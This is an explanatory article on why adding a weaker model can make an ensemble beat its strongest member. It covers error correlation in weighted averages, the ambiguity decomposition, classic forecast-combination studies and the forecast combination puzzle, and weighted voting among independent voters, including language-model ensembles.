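# Why Adding a Weaker Model to a Stronger One Can Beat the Stronger Model: Diversity and Quality in Ensembles

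## Ensembles and the question of the weaker member

In machine learning, an ensemble is a group of models together with a rule that combines their outputs into one. People usually build ensembles to get a more accurate result than any single model would give. A weaker model sometimes improves the group more than the second most accurate model would, because it gets right some of what the strongest model gets wrong. The natural approach of combining the few most accurate models therefore may not produce the best ensemble. But adding a weaker model can just as easily make the result less accurate. The outcome depends on how accurate each model is, where each one makes mistakes, and how the rule combines their answers.

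Theisen, Kim and colleagues, in *When are ensembles really effective?*, trace the idea of ensembles to Condorcet's eighteenth-century theorem about juries. Polikar (2009), in *Ensemble learning*, dates one of the earliest proposals in machine learning to 1979, when Dasarathy and Sheela divided a problem among two or more classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories). Interest grew around 1990, when Hansen and Salamon combined similar neural networks and Schapire proved that many weak classifiers can be combined into a strong one. Ensemble builders now have far more models to choose from. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models*, count over 182,000 language models in a single public library.

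### The basic terms

A model takes an input and returns a prediction. It might return a category for a photograph, an answer to an exam question, or a number based on today's weather readings. Scoring a prediction means comparing it with the true answer, called the label.

When answers are simply right or wrong, a model's accuracy is the fraction it gets right and its error rate is the fraction it gets wrong, so a model with 80% accuracy has an error rate of 20%. Numerical predictions can miss by a little or a lot, so they are usually scored by squared error, which is the square of the difference between the prediction and the true value. If the temperature turns out to be 10 degrees, a forecast of 12 has a squared error of 4 and a forecast of 7 has a squared error of 9. Both kinds of score are most informative on held-out data, which consists of labelled examples that nobody used to train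 the models or choose among them.

The models in an ensemble are called its members, and the rule that joins their outputs is called the combiner. The simplest combiner is the average. The average of the two forecasts above is 9.5 degrees, with a squared error of 0.25. This is a smaller error than the better forecast has alone, because the two forecasts miss in opposite directions. A weighted average gives some members more influence than others, with weights that normally add up to one. Both rules also work on probabilities, such as each model's estimate of the chance of rain.

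When answers are not numbers, an ensemble combines them by voting. In a majority vote, the ensemble gives the answer that more than half its members chose. Some writers also call it a majority vote when the most common answer wins with less than half the votes. The two rules can give different results when a question has many possible answers. A weighted vote counts some members' votes more than others, usually those of the more accurate members.

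A router sends each question to one member, ideally the one most likely to get it right, and the other members don't answer. An aggregator is a language model that reads the members' answers and writes a final one. The term comes from *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which calls the models that supply the answers "proposers". The paper's instructions to the aggregator warn that some of the answers may be biased or incorrect. An aggregator can write an answer that no member gave, which a vote cannot do, but it can also reject a correct answer from a member.

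### Ten questions

Suppose three models, A, B and C, take a ten-question test, and the ensemble answers by majority vote. The ensemble is wrong whenever at least two of the models are wrong. The table shows three ways their mistakes could be distributed across the questions.

| Models' accuracy (A, B, C) | A misses | B misses | C misses | Vote misses | Vote's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 80%, 80% | 9, 10 | 9, 10 | 9, 10 | 9, 10 | 80% |
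| 80%, 70%, 70% | 9, 10 | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | none | 100% |
| 80%, 70%, 70% | 9, 10 | 8, 9, 10 | 7, 8, 9 | 8, 9, 10 | 70% |

In the top row, the three models make identical mistakes, so the vote changes nothing. Oza (2009), in *Ensemble Data Mining Methods*, compares this to a committee whose members always agree, so any one of them would do. In the middle row, two of the models are worse, but the vote is perfect because no two models miss the same question, which leaves at least two correct votes on each one. Models whose mistakes don't overlap in this way are complementary.

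The middle row is an extreme case because its eight mistakes fall on eight different questions. Even if their mistakes were independent, two models that are each wrong 30% of the time would both be wrong on about 9% of questions. Real models tend to overlap more than that, since they often learn from similar data and get the same hard questions wrong. In the bottom row, the three models have the same accuracies as in the middle row, but B and C both miss question 8, which A got right, and the vote scores ten points lower than A alone.

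### Better than what?

Saying that an ensemble "works" can mean that it beats its average member, its best member, or a different ensemble of the same size made up of the top-ranked models. People arguing about diversity often slip from one meaning to another. The perfect vote in the middle row happens to beat all three. Its members average 73.3%, its best member scores 80%, and if the three 80% models from the top row are the most accurate ones available, a vote among those also scores 80%.

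It usually matters a good deal whether an ensemble is compared with its average member or its best one. Suppose three models answer ten questions by majority vote. The first misses only question 10 and scores 90%. The second misses questions 1 to 4 and the third misses questions 3 to 6, so each scores 60%. The vote fails on questions 3 and 4 and scores 80%. The average member scores 70%, so the vote cuts the average error rate by a third, from 30% to 20%. Theisen and colleagues measure an ensemble's benefit by this proportional reduction. But the best member scores 90%, so the ensemble's lift, the difference between its accuracy and its best member's, is minus ten points.

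The best-known guarantee in the field compares an ensemble with its average member. Krogh and Vedelsby proved in 1994 that when an ensemble averages its members' numerical predictions, its squared error is never greater than the average of the members' squared errors. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, object that people often wrongly cite this result as the reason all ensembles work, although it depends on squared error and averaging. Brown, Wyatt and colleagues (2004), in *Diversity Creation Methods*, point out that even where the result applies, one member may still do better than the ensemble. For voting, Theisen and colleagues prove that "competent" ensembles, meaning those that satisfy a condition on how often large shares of the members are wrong together, "never hurt performance", again compared with the average member. According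 to Polikar, a combination of classifiers is not guaranteed to beat its best member or, except in special cases, even its average member.

The average member is still a reasonable comparison for someone who cannot tell which model is best. Such a person can only pick one at random, and Brown and colleagues note that averaging the models' outputs does better over many cases than a random pick. Polikar thinks this protection against an unlucky choice is perhaps the main reason people use ensembles. It matters much less to someone who has tested the models and knows which is strongest.

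An ensemble can lose to its best member even when all its members are accurate and diverse. Dietterich's 2000 review, *Ensemble Methods in Machine Learning*, repeats a claim from Hansen and Salamon that, taken literally, rules this out. It says that an ensemble is more accurate than any of its members if and only if the members are accurate, meaning better than random guessing, and diverse, meaning that they make different errors on new examples. The bottom row of the table is a counterexample. No two models miss the same set of questions, and all three beat a coin toss on yes-or-no questions, yet the vote loses to A. Brown and colleagues explain that the calculation behind the claim also assumes that every member is equally likely to be right and that the members' errors are statistically independent. An ensemble with a clearly weaker member violates the equal-accuracy assumption.

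Anyone who compares an ensemble with its best member must also decide how to identify that member. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, mainly uses the model that scored highest on the same questions used to test the vote, and runs a separate check with a model chosen using held-out data. *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, picks the best member separately for each combination of dataset, prompt and random seed. These are demanding standards, because a user has to choose a model before seeing the test and will sometimes choose the wrong one.

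*Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, a chapter of the textbook *Combining Pattern Classifiers*, makes the claim most relevant to choosing members, which is that giving up some individual accuracy for diversity can produce a more accurate ensemble than the top-ranked models would form. The two ensembles should be the same size, so that the comparison reflects which models are chosen and not how many. For a pair, the question is whether the best model does better with a weaker partner than with the second-best model. Even if it does, both pairs might do worse than the best model alone, in which case it makes sense to use that model alone.

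### Different models, or one model several times

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. With repeated sampling, one can therefore build something like an ensemble from a single model by asking it the question several times and combining the answers with a vote or an aggregator. Chen and colleagues treat this as equivalent to combining several identical models. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, call the variety among one model's answers in-model diversity and the variety from using different models cross-model diversity.

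If six different models together beat one answer from the best of them, the gain may come from the differences between the models or simply from having six answers. Repeated sampling, which here means giving the best model six attempts as well, can show which. Li and colleagues make this comparison with the same aggregator for both sets of answers, and Wang and colleagues compare several proposers with one proposer that supplies the same number of answers. *Mixture-of-Models* (2026) describes a system in which different models answer over several rounds, and reports a check that repeats the whole procedure with only the best single model.

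Both sides of a comparison should use the same amount of computation. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, illustrates this with a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer. Three rounds take seven calls to the model. If the final answer is better than the first, the criticism may have helped, but seven independent attempts and a vote might also have improved on the first answer. Mirzaei measures computation by counting every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model generates, including drafts and critiques that the user never sees. Clock time would be a poor substitute because it depends on the hardware and on how many calls can run at once. Since a question can be repeated any number of times, repeated sampling gives a curve of accuracy against tokens generated. Another method is worth using only if its accuracy is above that curve at the number of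 tokens it generates.

Counting tokens or calls is a fair way to compare ensembles when everything runs on one model, but not when the members differ in size, because each token from a large model takes more computation than a token from a small one. Suppose that an answer from the large model takes eight times as much computation as an answer from the small one. One large answer plus eight small ones then takes as much computation as two large answers, so a fair comparison would set those nine answers against two large ones, not nine. A weaker member often needs less computation, and a comparison with equal numbers of calls ignores this advantage. An aggregator also uses computation to read all the members' answers, which Mirzaei's count of generated tokens leaves out. The earlier study that Mirzaei re-ran had counted the input text as well.

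An aggregator is itself a model and might have answered well on its own. Kim (2026), in *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?*, therefore tests it under four conditions: with no members' answers, with one answer and the remaining slots empty, with one answer copied into every slot, and with several separately generated answers. Comparing the last condition with the first measures how much the members' answers contribute in total. Measuring what the additional answers contribute requires either the single answer or the copied answer as a baseline, and neither is neutral, because copies may sway the aggregator through repetition alone, while empty slots give it less input.

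## Averaging numbers: when a less accurate model improves the average

Simple algebra shows when a weighted average of two models' numerical predictions is more accurate than the stronger model alone. The result depends on the typical size of each model's errors and on the error correlation, which measures how strongly the two models' errors vary together.

### Two models and one weight

The stronger model's error on a question is e₁ and the weaker model's is e₂, where an error is the true value minus the prediction. We assume for now that both models are unbiased, meaning that each model's errors average zero. The standard deviations of the errors, s₁ and s₂, then measure their typical size, and s₁² and s₂² are the models' mean squared errors. The correlation between the errors, ρ, is 1 when they rise and fall together in exact proportion, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when they move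 in opposite directions in exact proportion.

Suppose the weaker model gets a weight of w and the stronger model gets the rest, 1 − w. Because the weights add up to one, the ensemble's error is the same weighted average of the two errors, (1 − w)e₁ + we₂. Squaring this and averaging over many questions gives the ensemble's mean squared error:

(1 − w)²s₁² + w²s₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρs₁s₂

Multiplying out and collecting the powers of w turns this into

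s₁² − 2ws₁(s₁ − ρs₂) + w²d², where d² = s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂

Here d² is the mean squared difference between the two models' predictions. When w is tiny, the w² term is negligible, so the middle term decides whether the ensemble's error falls below s₁². It does so exactly when s₁ is greater than ρs₂. The weaker model therefore gets a positive weight exactly when ρ is below s₁/s₂. The best weight, and the mean squared error it produces, are

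w = s₁(s₁ − ρs₂) / d² and s₁²s₂²(1 − ρ²) / d²

Clements (2017), in *Sir Clive W.J. Granger's Contributions to Forecasting*, gives equivalent formulas and adds that for two equally accurate models the minimum is s²(1 + ρ)/2. This is lower than either model's own error unless ρ is 1.

When the stronger model misses by one unit, the weaker model misses by ρs₂/s₁ units in the same direction, on average. The condition requires this number to be less than one, which means the weaker prediction tends to lie on the same side of the stronger prediction as the truth does. The weaker prediction may overshoot the truth by a lot on any given question, but moving the stronger prediction slightly towards it reduces the error on average.

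A plain average fixes w at one half, so its condition is stricter. The average's mean squared error is (s₁² + s₂² + 2ρs₁s₂)/4, which is below s₁² exactly when (s₂/s₁)² + 2ρ(s₂/s₁) is less than 3. The table gives both limits on how inaccurate the weaker model can be, with the stronger model's standard deviation set to 1.

| Error correlation | A plain average helps if s₂ is below | Some positive weight helps if s₂ is below |
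|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 1.54 | 5.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.30 | 2.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.25 |
| 0.95 | 1.03 | 1.05 |

If the two models' errors are uncorrelated, a plain average can beat the stronger model even when the weaker model's mean squared error is almost three times as large. If the errors have a correlation of 0.95, the weaker model has to be nearly as accurate as the stronger one.

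### The third-ranked model as the better partner

Suppose someone has three unbiased models and wants to pair the best one, A, with one of the others. A's errors have a standard deviation of 1. B is almost as accurate, at 1.05, but its errors have a correlation of 0.95 with A's. C is clearly worse, at 1.3, but its errors have a correlation of only 0.2 with A's.

| | A with B | A with C |
|---|---|---|
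| Partner's own mean squared error | 1.10 | 1.69 |
| Error correlation with A | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Correlation at which the partner's best weight is zero | 0.952 | 0.769 |
| Best weight on the partner | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| Mean squared error with the best weights | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Mean squared error with a plain average | 1.02 | 0.80 |

A alone has a mean squared error of 1. Adding B to A achieves almost nothing because B's correlation with A is just under the limit. B's best weight is about 2%, which improves the error only in the fifth decimal place, and a plain average of A and B is worse than A alone. Adding C cuts the error by a quarter with the best weights and by a fifth with a plain average, even though C's own error is 69% larger than A's. Choosing the two most accurate models would therefore give A and B, which is a worse pair than A and C.

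If C's standard deviation rose above about 1.54, a plain average of A and C would do worse than A alone. Above about 1.57, it would also do worse than a plain average of A and B.

### When the best weight is negative

If ρ is above s₁/s₂, the formula gives the weaker model a negative weight. For example, if a model is as inaccurate as C but its errors have a correlation of 0.9 with A's, then when A misses by one unit, this model misses by 1.17 units in the same direction, on average. Because it tends to exaggerate A's errors, the gap between the two predictions indicates the direction of A's error. The best weights are about 1.49 on A and −0.49 on the weaker model. If A predicts 12 degrees and the weaker model predicts 14, the ensemble predicts about 11. The ensemble's mean squared error is 0.92, lower than A's. If weights can't be negative, the best choice is A alone.

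When ρ is exactly s₁/s₂, the weaker model cannot improve the average with either a positive or a negative weight. This happens, for example, when its prediction is the stronger model's prediction plus irrelevant noise. *Combining Forecasts* (Wallis, 2011) describes the general case, in which a forecast that is already the best possible one gets all the weight and combining it with an inferior forecast gains nothing.

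Wallis also works through an example of Granger's in which the least informed forecast gets a negative weight. Two forecasters both know some public information, and each also has some private information that is unrelated to everything else. Their plain average gives the public information its full effect but halves the effect of each private piece. Adding the two forecasts gives each private piece its full effect but counts the public information twice. Including a third forecast with a weight of −1 removes the double counting, even though that forecast uses only the public information and is worse than either of the others. The result is the forecast that someone with all the information would have made.

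### Error equals average error minus spread

The two-model formula requires the correlation between the models' errors. Krogh and Vedelsby derived a relation in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* that holds for any number of models and on each individual question.

Let y be the true value, fᵢ the prediction of member i, wᵢ its weight, and F the ensemble's prediction, which is the weighted average of the fᵢ. The weights are zero or more and add up to one. Each member's error can be split into two steps, from the member to the ensemble and from the ensemble to the truth:

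fᵢ − y = (fᵢ − F) + (F − y)

Squaring both sides and taking the weighted average over members produces three terms. One is the average of (fᵢ − F)², which is the members' spread around the ensemble. Another is (F − y)², the ensemble's own squared error. The cross term is 2(F − y) times the weighted average of fᵢ − F, and that average is zero because F is the weighted average of the fᵢ. Rearranging gives

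ensemble's squared error = members' average squared error − members' average spread

Krogh and Vedelsby call the spread the "ambiguity", and the result is usually called the ambiguity decomposition. The earlier temperature forecasts of 12 and 7 degrees had squared errors of 4 and 9, which average 6.5. Both forecasts are 2.5 degrees from their average, so the spread is 2.5 squared, or 6.25. Subtracting the spread from 6.5 leaves 0.25, which is the squared error of the averaged forecast.

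Since the spread is an average of squares, it can't be negative, which proves the guarantee that the ensemble never does worse than its average member. No assumption about bias or correlation went into the proof. Nobody needs the true answers to measure the spread, either, so an ensemble builder can measure it on unlabelled data. (Researchers have since found versions of the decomposition for other measures of error.)

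An average beats its best member only if the spread is larger than the gap between the members' average error and the best member's error. For a plain average of A and B, the average error is 1.051, so the gap is 0.051. The spread is only 0.027, so the average doesn't beat the better model. For A and C, the gap is 0.345 but the spread is 0.543, so the average does beat it. Adding a weaker model always raises the average error, so it helps only if it raises the spread by more. For two models with equal weights, this condition is the same as the limit of 3 derived above.

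Krogh and Vedelsby also give a condition for the best weights. For every model with a positive weight, the model's error minus its mean squared distance from the ensemble must equal the ensemble's error. A model can be so inaccurate, or so similar to the rest, that its best weight is zero. The condition also gives a simple test for adding a new model, which should get some weight if its error minus its mean squared distance from the current ensemble is below that ensemble's error. If the current ensemble is A alone, with an error of 1, C passes easily at 1.69 − 2.17 = −0.48, and B barely passes at 1.1025 − 0.1075 = 0.995.

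### The airline forecasts

*The Combination of Forecasts* (1969), which made forecast averaging a research field, is based on twelve months of airline data. Bates and Granger began by observing that people with two forecasts usually try to find the better one and discard the other. They thought this unwise for anyone who wants the best possible forecast, because the discarded one nearly always contains some independent information. It may use other variables, or assume a different relationship between the same ones. They warned that in the second case the combination won't necessarily beat the better forecast.

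Bates and Granger used monthly forecasts of passenger miles flown in 1953. One set came from exponential smoothing, which predicts from a running average that gives recent months more weight. The other came from the Box-Jenkins method, which fits a statistical model of how each month depends on earlier ones. Barnard had shown in 1963 that a plain average of the two did better than either. Bates and Granger generalised this by weighting each method according to its past errors.

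Liu and Vasnev (2026), in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, reprint the monthly errors. The mean squared error was 196 for exponential smoothing, 188 for Box-Jenkins and 150 for their plain average, which is 20% lower than the better method's. In five of the twelve months, the two methods missed in opposite directions. In July, for example, the errors were −24 and 10, and the average missed by 7. In March, both forecasts were far too low, with errors of 18 and 24, so averaging could do little to reduce the error.

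The error correlation is about 0.56, well below the limit of 0.98 for two methods this close in accuracy. The best weights in hindsight, 0.47 and 0.53, would have given a mean squared error that also rounds to 150. The example shows that errors cancel, but it provides little evidence about clearly weaker models, because exponential smoothing was barely weaker.

A less famous example from the same paper is a better test. Bates and Granger forecast an index of output for Britain's gas, electricity and water industries from 1950 to 1965, using a straight-line trend and an exponential trend. Hendry and Clements (2002) recalculated the results in *Pooling of Forecasts*. The squared errors summed to 263.3 for the straight line and 84.4 for the exponential, so the weaker model had more than three times the error. Combining the two with a weight of 0.16 on the straight line still reduced the total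 to 78.8. The weaker model was worth including only with a small weight, since a plain average would have had a total of about 110, based on the published errors, which is worse than the exponential alone.

### Biased and drifting errors

The derivation assumed unbiased models, but neither model in the output example was unbiased. The straight line tended to predict too low and the exponential trend too high, so much of their apparently useful diversity came from opposite biases. Hendry and Clements removed these biases by adding each model's average past error to its next forecast, which a forecaster could have done at the time. The exponential trend's total fell to 77.0, lower than the original combination's. The straight line's total fell to 211.9, but its best weight was now −0.22, so giving it any positive weight no longer helped.

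The formulas still work for biased models if s₁² and s₂² are mean squared errors and ρ is the average product of the errors divided by s₁s₂. With these definitions, ρ for the two trends was about 0.32 before the correction and 0.76 after it. The weaker trend gets a positive weight only if ρ is below a limit, which was about 0.6 both times. A weaker model can therefore seem useful when the stronger one only needs recalibrating. Hendry and Clements complain that studies usually compare a combination with the uncorrected forecasts, which makes combining look more effective than it is.

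The airline forecasts have a related problem. Liu and Vasnev found that the errors of the plain average were strongly autocorrelated, so when the average was too low one month, it tended to be too low the next. Adding half of the previous month's error to the next forecast lowers the mean squared error from 150 to 103, a bigger improvement than averaging had made.

Liu and Vasnev correct the average, but the same correction can be applied to exponential smoothing alone from February to December, the months for which the published errors allow it. Exponential smoothing then has a mean squared error of about 100, against about 112 for the corrected average over the same months. The correction makes Box-Jenkins worse, with an error of about 217, which raises the average's error. In hindsight, giving Box-Jenkins a weight of about 0.18 would still have improved on corrected exponential smoothing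 alone, but the equal-weight average does not. Eleven months are too few to settle anything about the two methods, but they do show that the field's founding example depends on leaving an easily predictable error in place.

The derivation also assumed that s₁, s₂ and ρ stay the same. They often change in economics, and Hendry and Clements argue that this is a reason to average. In their simulations, an outcome depends on two variables, and each of two models uses only one of them. In one set-up, the models are equally accurate until one variable suddenly shifts by one standard deviation. The model that ignores this variable then has a mean squared error of 2.24 and the other has 1.28, but their plain average has 0.95. A weighted average, with weights estimated from data before the shift, has 0.99. When the shift is twice as large, the plain average has an error of 1.76, which is worse than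 the better model's 1.47 but far better than the other model's 5.25. A forecaster wouldn't know in advance which variable was going to shift, so they couldn't know which model to choose.

### The forecast combination puzzle

Nobody knows s₁, s₂ and ρ exactly, so forecasters estimate them from past errors and put the estimates into the formula for the best weights. On new data, weights chosen this way often give less accurate forecasts than a plain average. Stock and Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004, but the finding is older. In *Combining forecasts*, Clemen (1989) reviewed some two hundred publications and reported that simple methods often performed well compared with complex ones. Weights that relied on estimated correlations had done especially badly in a 1974 comparison by Newbold and Granger. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) report in *Forecast combinations*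 that an equal-weight combination came third for yearly data in the large M4 forecasting competition.

*Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts* (Elliott, 2011) compares plain and weighted averages of professional forecasts of American GDP. Elliott formed 9,015 groups of three forecasters, estimated the best weights on the first two-thirds of each group's record and tested them on the rest. The weighted average necessarily beat the plain average on the data used to estimate the weights, but the plain average was more accurate on the later data in 64% of the groups.

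The evidence on estimated weights is mixed. Winkler and Makridakis (1983), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, compared five ways of estimating weights and found two that beat the plain average. According to Clemen, their results confirmed that it is usually better to ignore correlations when setting weights. Krogh and Vedelsby also improved on equal weights in a small experiment with five neural networks, using held-out data to estimate each network's error. Held-out data matters because, as Sollich and Krogh warn, choosing weights to minimise error on the training data can easily lead to overfitting, where the weights fit the quirks of those examples and do worse on new ones.

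Estimation error is the best-studied explanation. Clemen and Winkler (1986) point out that estimates of how errors vary together are unstable without a lot of data, particularly when the correlations are high. For example, if the correlation between models A and B were estimated at 0.97 when it was really 0.95, B's estimated weight would be −0.28 instead of 0.02.

Elliott's rough rule is that estimating the weights for m forecasts from T past observations increases the mean squared error by a proportion of about (m − 1)/T. In a simulation with four forecasts and 40 observations, where equal weights were best, the rule gives an increase of 7.5%, and the plain average did about 7% better than estimated weights. For two models, the increase is about 1/T. A plain average of A and B has 2.4% more error than the best weights would give, so estimating the weights becomes the better choice after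 about 40 observations. For A and C, the plain average has 7.3% more error, and about 14 observations are enough.

Estimation error can explain the puzzle only if the best weights would have improved accuracy only a little, and Elliott shows that this is often so. Suppose all the forecasts are equally accurate, no two have negatively correlated errors and no best weight is negative. A plain average then has at most 11% more error than the best weights with three forecasts, and at most 25% more with four. With two equally accurate forecasts, equal weights are the best weights. These conditions roughly fit the professional forecasters, who were similarly accurate. Most of their errors were strongly correlated, and only one of 1,229 pairs had a negative correlation.

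They don't fit an ensemble with a clearly weaker member. In the output example, a plain average had about 40% more error than the best weights. Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, similarly object to the plain average's reputation for robustness. Many of the studies behind it used prescreened forecasts, with no really poor ones to spoil the average, and researchers may also be less inclined to report cases where averaging did badly. One of their examples averages a nearly perfect model with a forecast that ignores the only useful variable. If that variable accounts for half the variation in the outcome, the average has 25% more error than the good model alone, however much data there is.

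Qian and colleagues think that part of the puzzle comes from pursuing the wrong goal. Sometimes a combination can beat every member, and sometimes it can at most match the best one. Looking for the best weights adds error that grows roughly in proportion to the number of forecasts, whereas trying to match the best member adds error that grows only with the logarithm of that number. When no combination can beat the best member, a forecaster who looks for the best weights adds the larger error without any benefit.

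Another explanation is that the usual statistical tests are too weak to detect better weights. In *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) simulated a case in which the best weights were 0.25 and 0.75. With fewer than 1,000 observations, the standard test detected the estimated weights' advantage over equal ones less than half the time. This helps explain why studies so often report no significant difference, but not why the plain average came out ahead in most of Elliott's groups.

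As a remedy, Frazier and colleagues propose fitting the models and their weights together, instead of fitting the models first. They report that this removes the puzzle in an example with daily stock returns. The method requires retraining the members, which rules out surveys of forecasters and most ready-made models.

Liu and Vasnev correct for autocorrelated errors without changing the ensemble's members. In surveys of American forecasters, their correction made estimated weights, which had been doing poorly on new data, competitive again. The benefit fades quickly as the last known error gets older, and it mostly disappears for forecasts four quarters ahead.

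Most of this research studies how to weight a fixed set of members, but a correlation too uncertain to set a weight may still be good enough to choose a partner. Weights based only on accuracy would give B more weight alongside A (0.48) than C (0.37). Yet with those weights, A and C have a mean squared error of 0.75, almost the same as with the best weights, while A and B have 1.02. Elliott tested a method that uses past errors only to choose which forecasts to include, then averages those equally. Among the groups of three professional forecasters, it was the worst of the three methods on new data only 12% of the time, compared with 29% for averaging everyone and 59% for the estimated weights.

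## Voting: answers a weaker model corrects and answers it spoils

An average shifts slightly whenever one member's prediction changes, but a vote changes only when a different answer wins. Adding a weaker model therefore affects a vote's accuracy only by correcting answers that were wrong or spoiling answers that were right. The lift is the share of answers it corrects minus the share it spoils.

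### Independent voters on yes-or-no questions

The classic result about voting is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Shapley and Grofman (1984) state it in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* for voters who all have the same probability p of being right, make their mistakes independently, and choose between two answers that are equally likely to be correct. The number of voters is odd, to avoid ties. If p is above one half, the majority becomes more accurate as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%. If p is below one half, its accuracy falls towards zero instead. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983) calculate in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* that with just thirteen voters, each right 80% of the time, the majority is right more than 99% of the time.

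Because the theorem assumes equal voters, it can't show what a weaker one does. Suppose instead that one voter is right with probability p and two others are each right with a lower probability q. All three are independent, and the majority decides. The two weaker voters change the outcome only when both of them disagree with the stronger one. They rescue an answer when the stronger voter is wrong and both of them are right, which has probability (1 − p)q². They damage an answer when the stronger voter is right and both of them are wrong, which has probability p(1 − q)². The lift is therefore

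(1 − p)q² − p(1 − q)²

and it is positive exactly when

(q/(1 − q))² > p/(1 − p)

The ratio p/(1 − p) is the voter's odds of being right. A voter with 80% accuracy has odds of 4 to 1. To improve on it, the two weaker voters each need odds better than 2 to 1 (the square root of 4), which means an accuracy above two thirds. Adding two 70% voters corrects 9.8% of the answers and spoils 7.2%, so accuracy rises to 82.6%. Adding two 60% voters corrects 7.2% and spoils 12.8%, so accuracy falls to 74.4%.

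| Stronger voter's accuracy | Two weaker voters help if each is above | Largest tolerable accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55.1% | 4.9 points |
| 70% | 60.4% | 9.6 points |
| 80% | 66.7% | 13.3 points |
| 90% | 75.0% | 15.0 points |
| 99% | 90.9% | 8.1 points |

Adding two weaker voters to one that is 99% accurate can help even if each weaker voter is wrong on 9% of questions, because if their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 0.81% of questions.

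Adding more weak voters can make up for their low accuracy, but it takes many of them. The majority vote of one 80% voter and four 60% voters is right 75.2% of the time. The strong voter needs twelve 60% voters alongside it before the majority beats it, with an accuracy of 80.6%. Grofman and colleagues list the general result as "Stupidity Can Sometimes Be Offset by Numbers".

The same accounting works for larger groups. Feld and Grofman (1984), in *The accuracy of group majority decisions in groups with added members*, write the effect of two new voters as the errors they reverse minus the correct decisions they overturn. The newcomers can change a decision only when the existing group is split by a single vote and both of them side with the minority. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (2017), in *Are Two Better than One?*, prove that adding two voters to a group with an odd number of members helps if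 the product of the newcomers' odds of being right exceeds the best existing member's odds. For example, adding one voter with 60% accuracy and one with 65% improves any odd-sized group of 70% voters, because 1.5 times 1.86 is 2.79 and a 70% voter's odds are 2.33.

Weak voters do less harm on questions with more than two options, because two of them can both be wrong without agreeing. Suppose there are four options, wrong votes are spread evenly over the three wrong ones, and the strongest voter's answer stands if all three voters disagree. The accuracy that two equally accurate voters need to improve on an 80% voter then falls from 66.7% to 53.6%. Two 60% voters raise the accuracy to 82.9%, whereas with two options they lowered it to 74.4%. Language models often prefer the same wrong option, however, so 82.9% is too high an estimate for them.

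### Weighting votes by the log of the odds

A plain majority gives a 60% voter and an 80% voter equal weight. Better weights reflect how strong the evidence from each vote is. If yes and no are equally likely at the start, a "yes" from an 80% voter makes yes four times as likely as no. When votes are independent, their odds multiply. Two 70% voters who answer "no" have combined odds of (0.7/0.3)² ≈ 5.44, which outweighs the strong voter's 4. Two 60% voters have combined odds of only 2.25, so the strong voter's answer is still more likely.

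Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which gives each voter a weight of

log(p/(1 − p))

When voters are independent, a vote with these weights always picks the answer more likely to be correct given everyone's votes, so no other rule can be more accurate. Using natural logarithms, the weights are 1.39 for an 80% voter, 0.85 for a 70% voter and 0.41 for a 60% voter. A voter who is right half the time has a weight of zero. A voter who is right less often than that has a negative weight, because their vote is evidence for the other answer. A voter's weight depends only on that voter's accuracy, so it stays the same in any group.

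Shapley and Grofman give an example with two strong voters, who are each right 90% of the time, and three weak voters, who are each right 60% of the time. A plain majority vote is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than one strong voter alone. A weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time. Each strong voter has a weight of 2.20 and the three weak voters have a combined weight of 1.22, so the weak voters decide the outcome only when the strong voters disagree.

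The best weights can also leave a weak voter with no influence. In another of their examples, the voters have accuracies of 70%, 60% and 55%. The two weaker voters' weights add up to 0.61, less than the strongest voter's 0.85, so the best rule is to always follow the 70% voter. Replacing the 55% voter with a 65% one raises the weaker pair's total to 1.02, so the best rule becomes a plain majority vote, which is right 71.9% of the time.

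Weighting the votes also reduces the number of weak voters needed. Four 60% voters have a combined weight of 1.62, enough to overrule an 80% voter when all four disagree with it. Overruling it only in that case raises the accuracy to 80.5%, about what a plain majority vote achieves with twelve weak voters instead of four.

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, extend the rule to language models answering questions with K options. The weight becomes log((K − 1)p/(1 − p)), which is positive for any model that does better than random guessing. They prove that the weighted vote beats the strongest model whenever the other models' combined weight exceeds the strongest model's.

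All of this assumes that voters are independent, and a small departure from independence can greatly reduce the group's accuracy. Grofman and colleagues describe a large group in which every voter, including one opinion leader, has 60% accuracy. Each of the others copies the leader with a probability of 0.2 and otherwise votes independently. When the leader is wrong, the 20% who copy are wrong too, and 60% of the remaining 80% are right. That is only 48% of the group, so the majority is wrong whenever the leader is. Copying therefore lowers the group's accuracy from nearly 100% to 60%, the same as a single voter's.

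### Why two single votes are not enough

Unlike three voters, two models that each answer once cannot beat the stronger model by voting. The vote changes nothing when they agree and is tied when they disagree. Breaking ties in favor of the stronger model gives the same accuracy as using it alone. Tossing a coin gives the average of the two models' accuracies, as Ben-Yashar and Nitzan show, which is lower unless the models are equally accurate. Weights don't help, because the model with the larger weight decides every disagreement. This holds however diverse the models are, because their two answers and overall accuracies aren't enough to identify the disagreements in which the weaker model is right.

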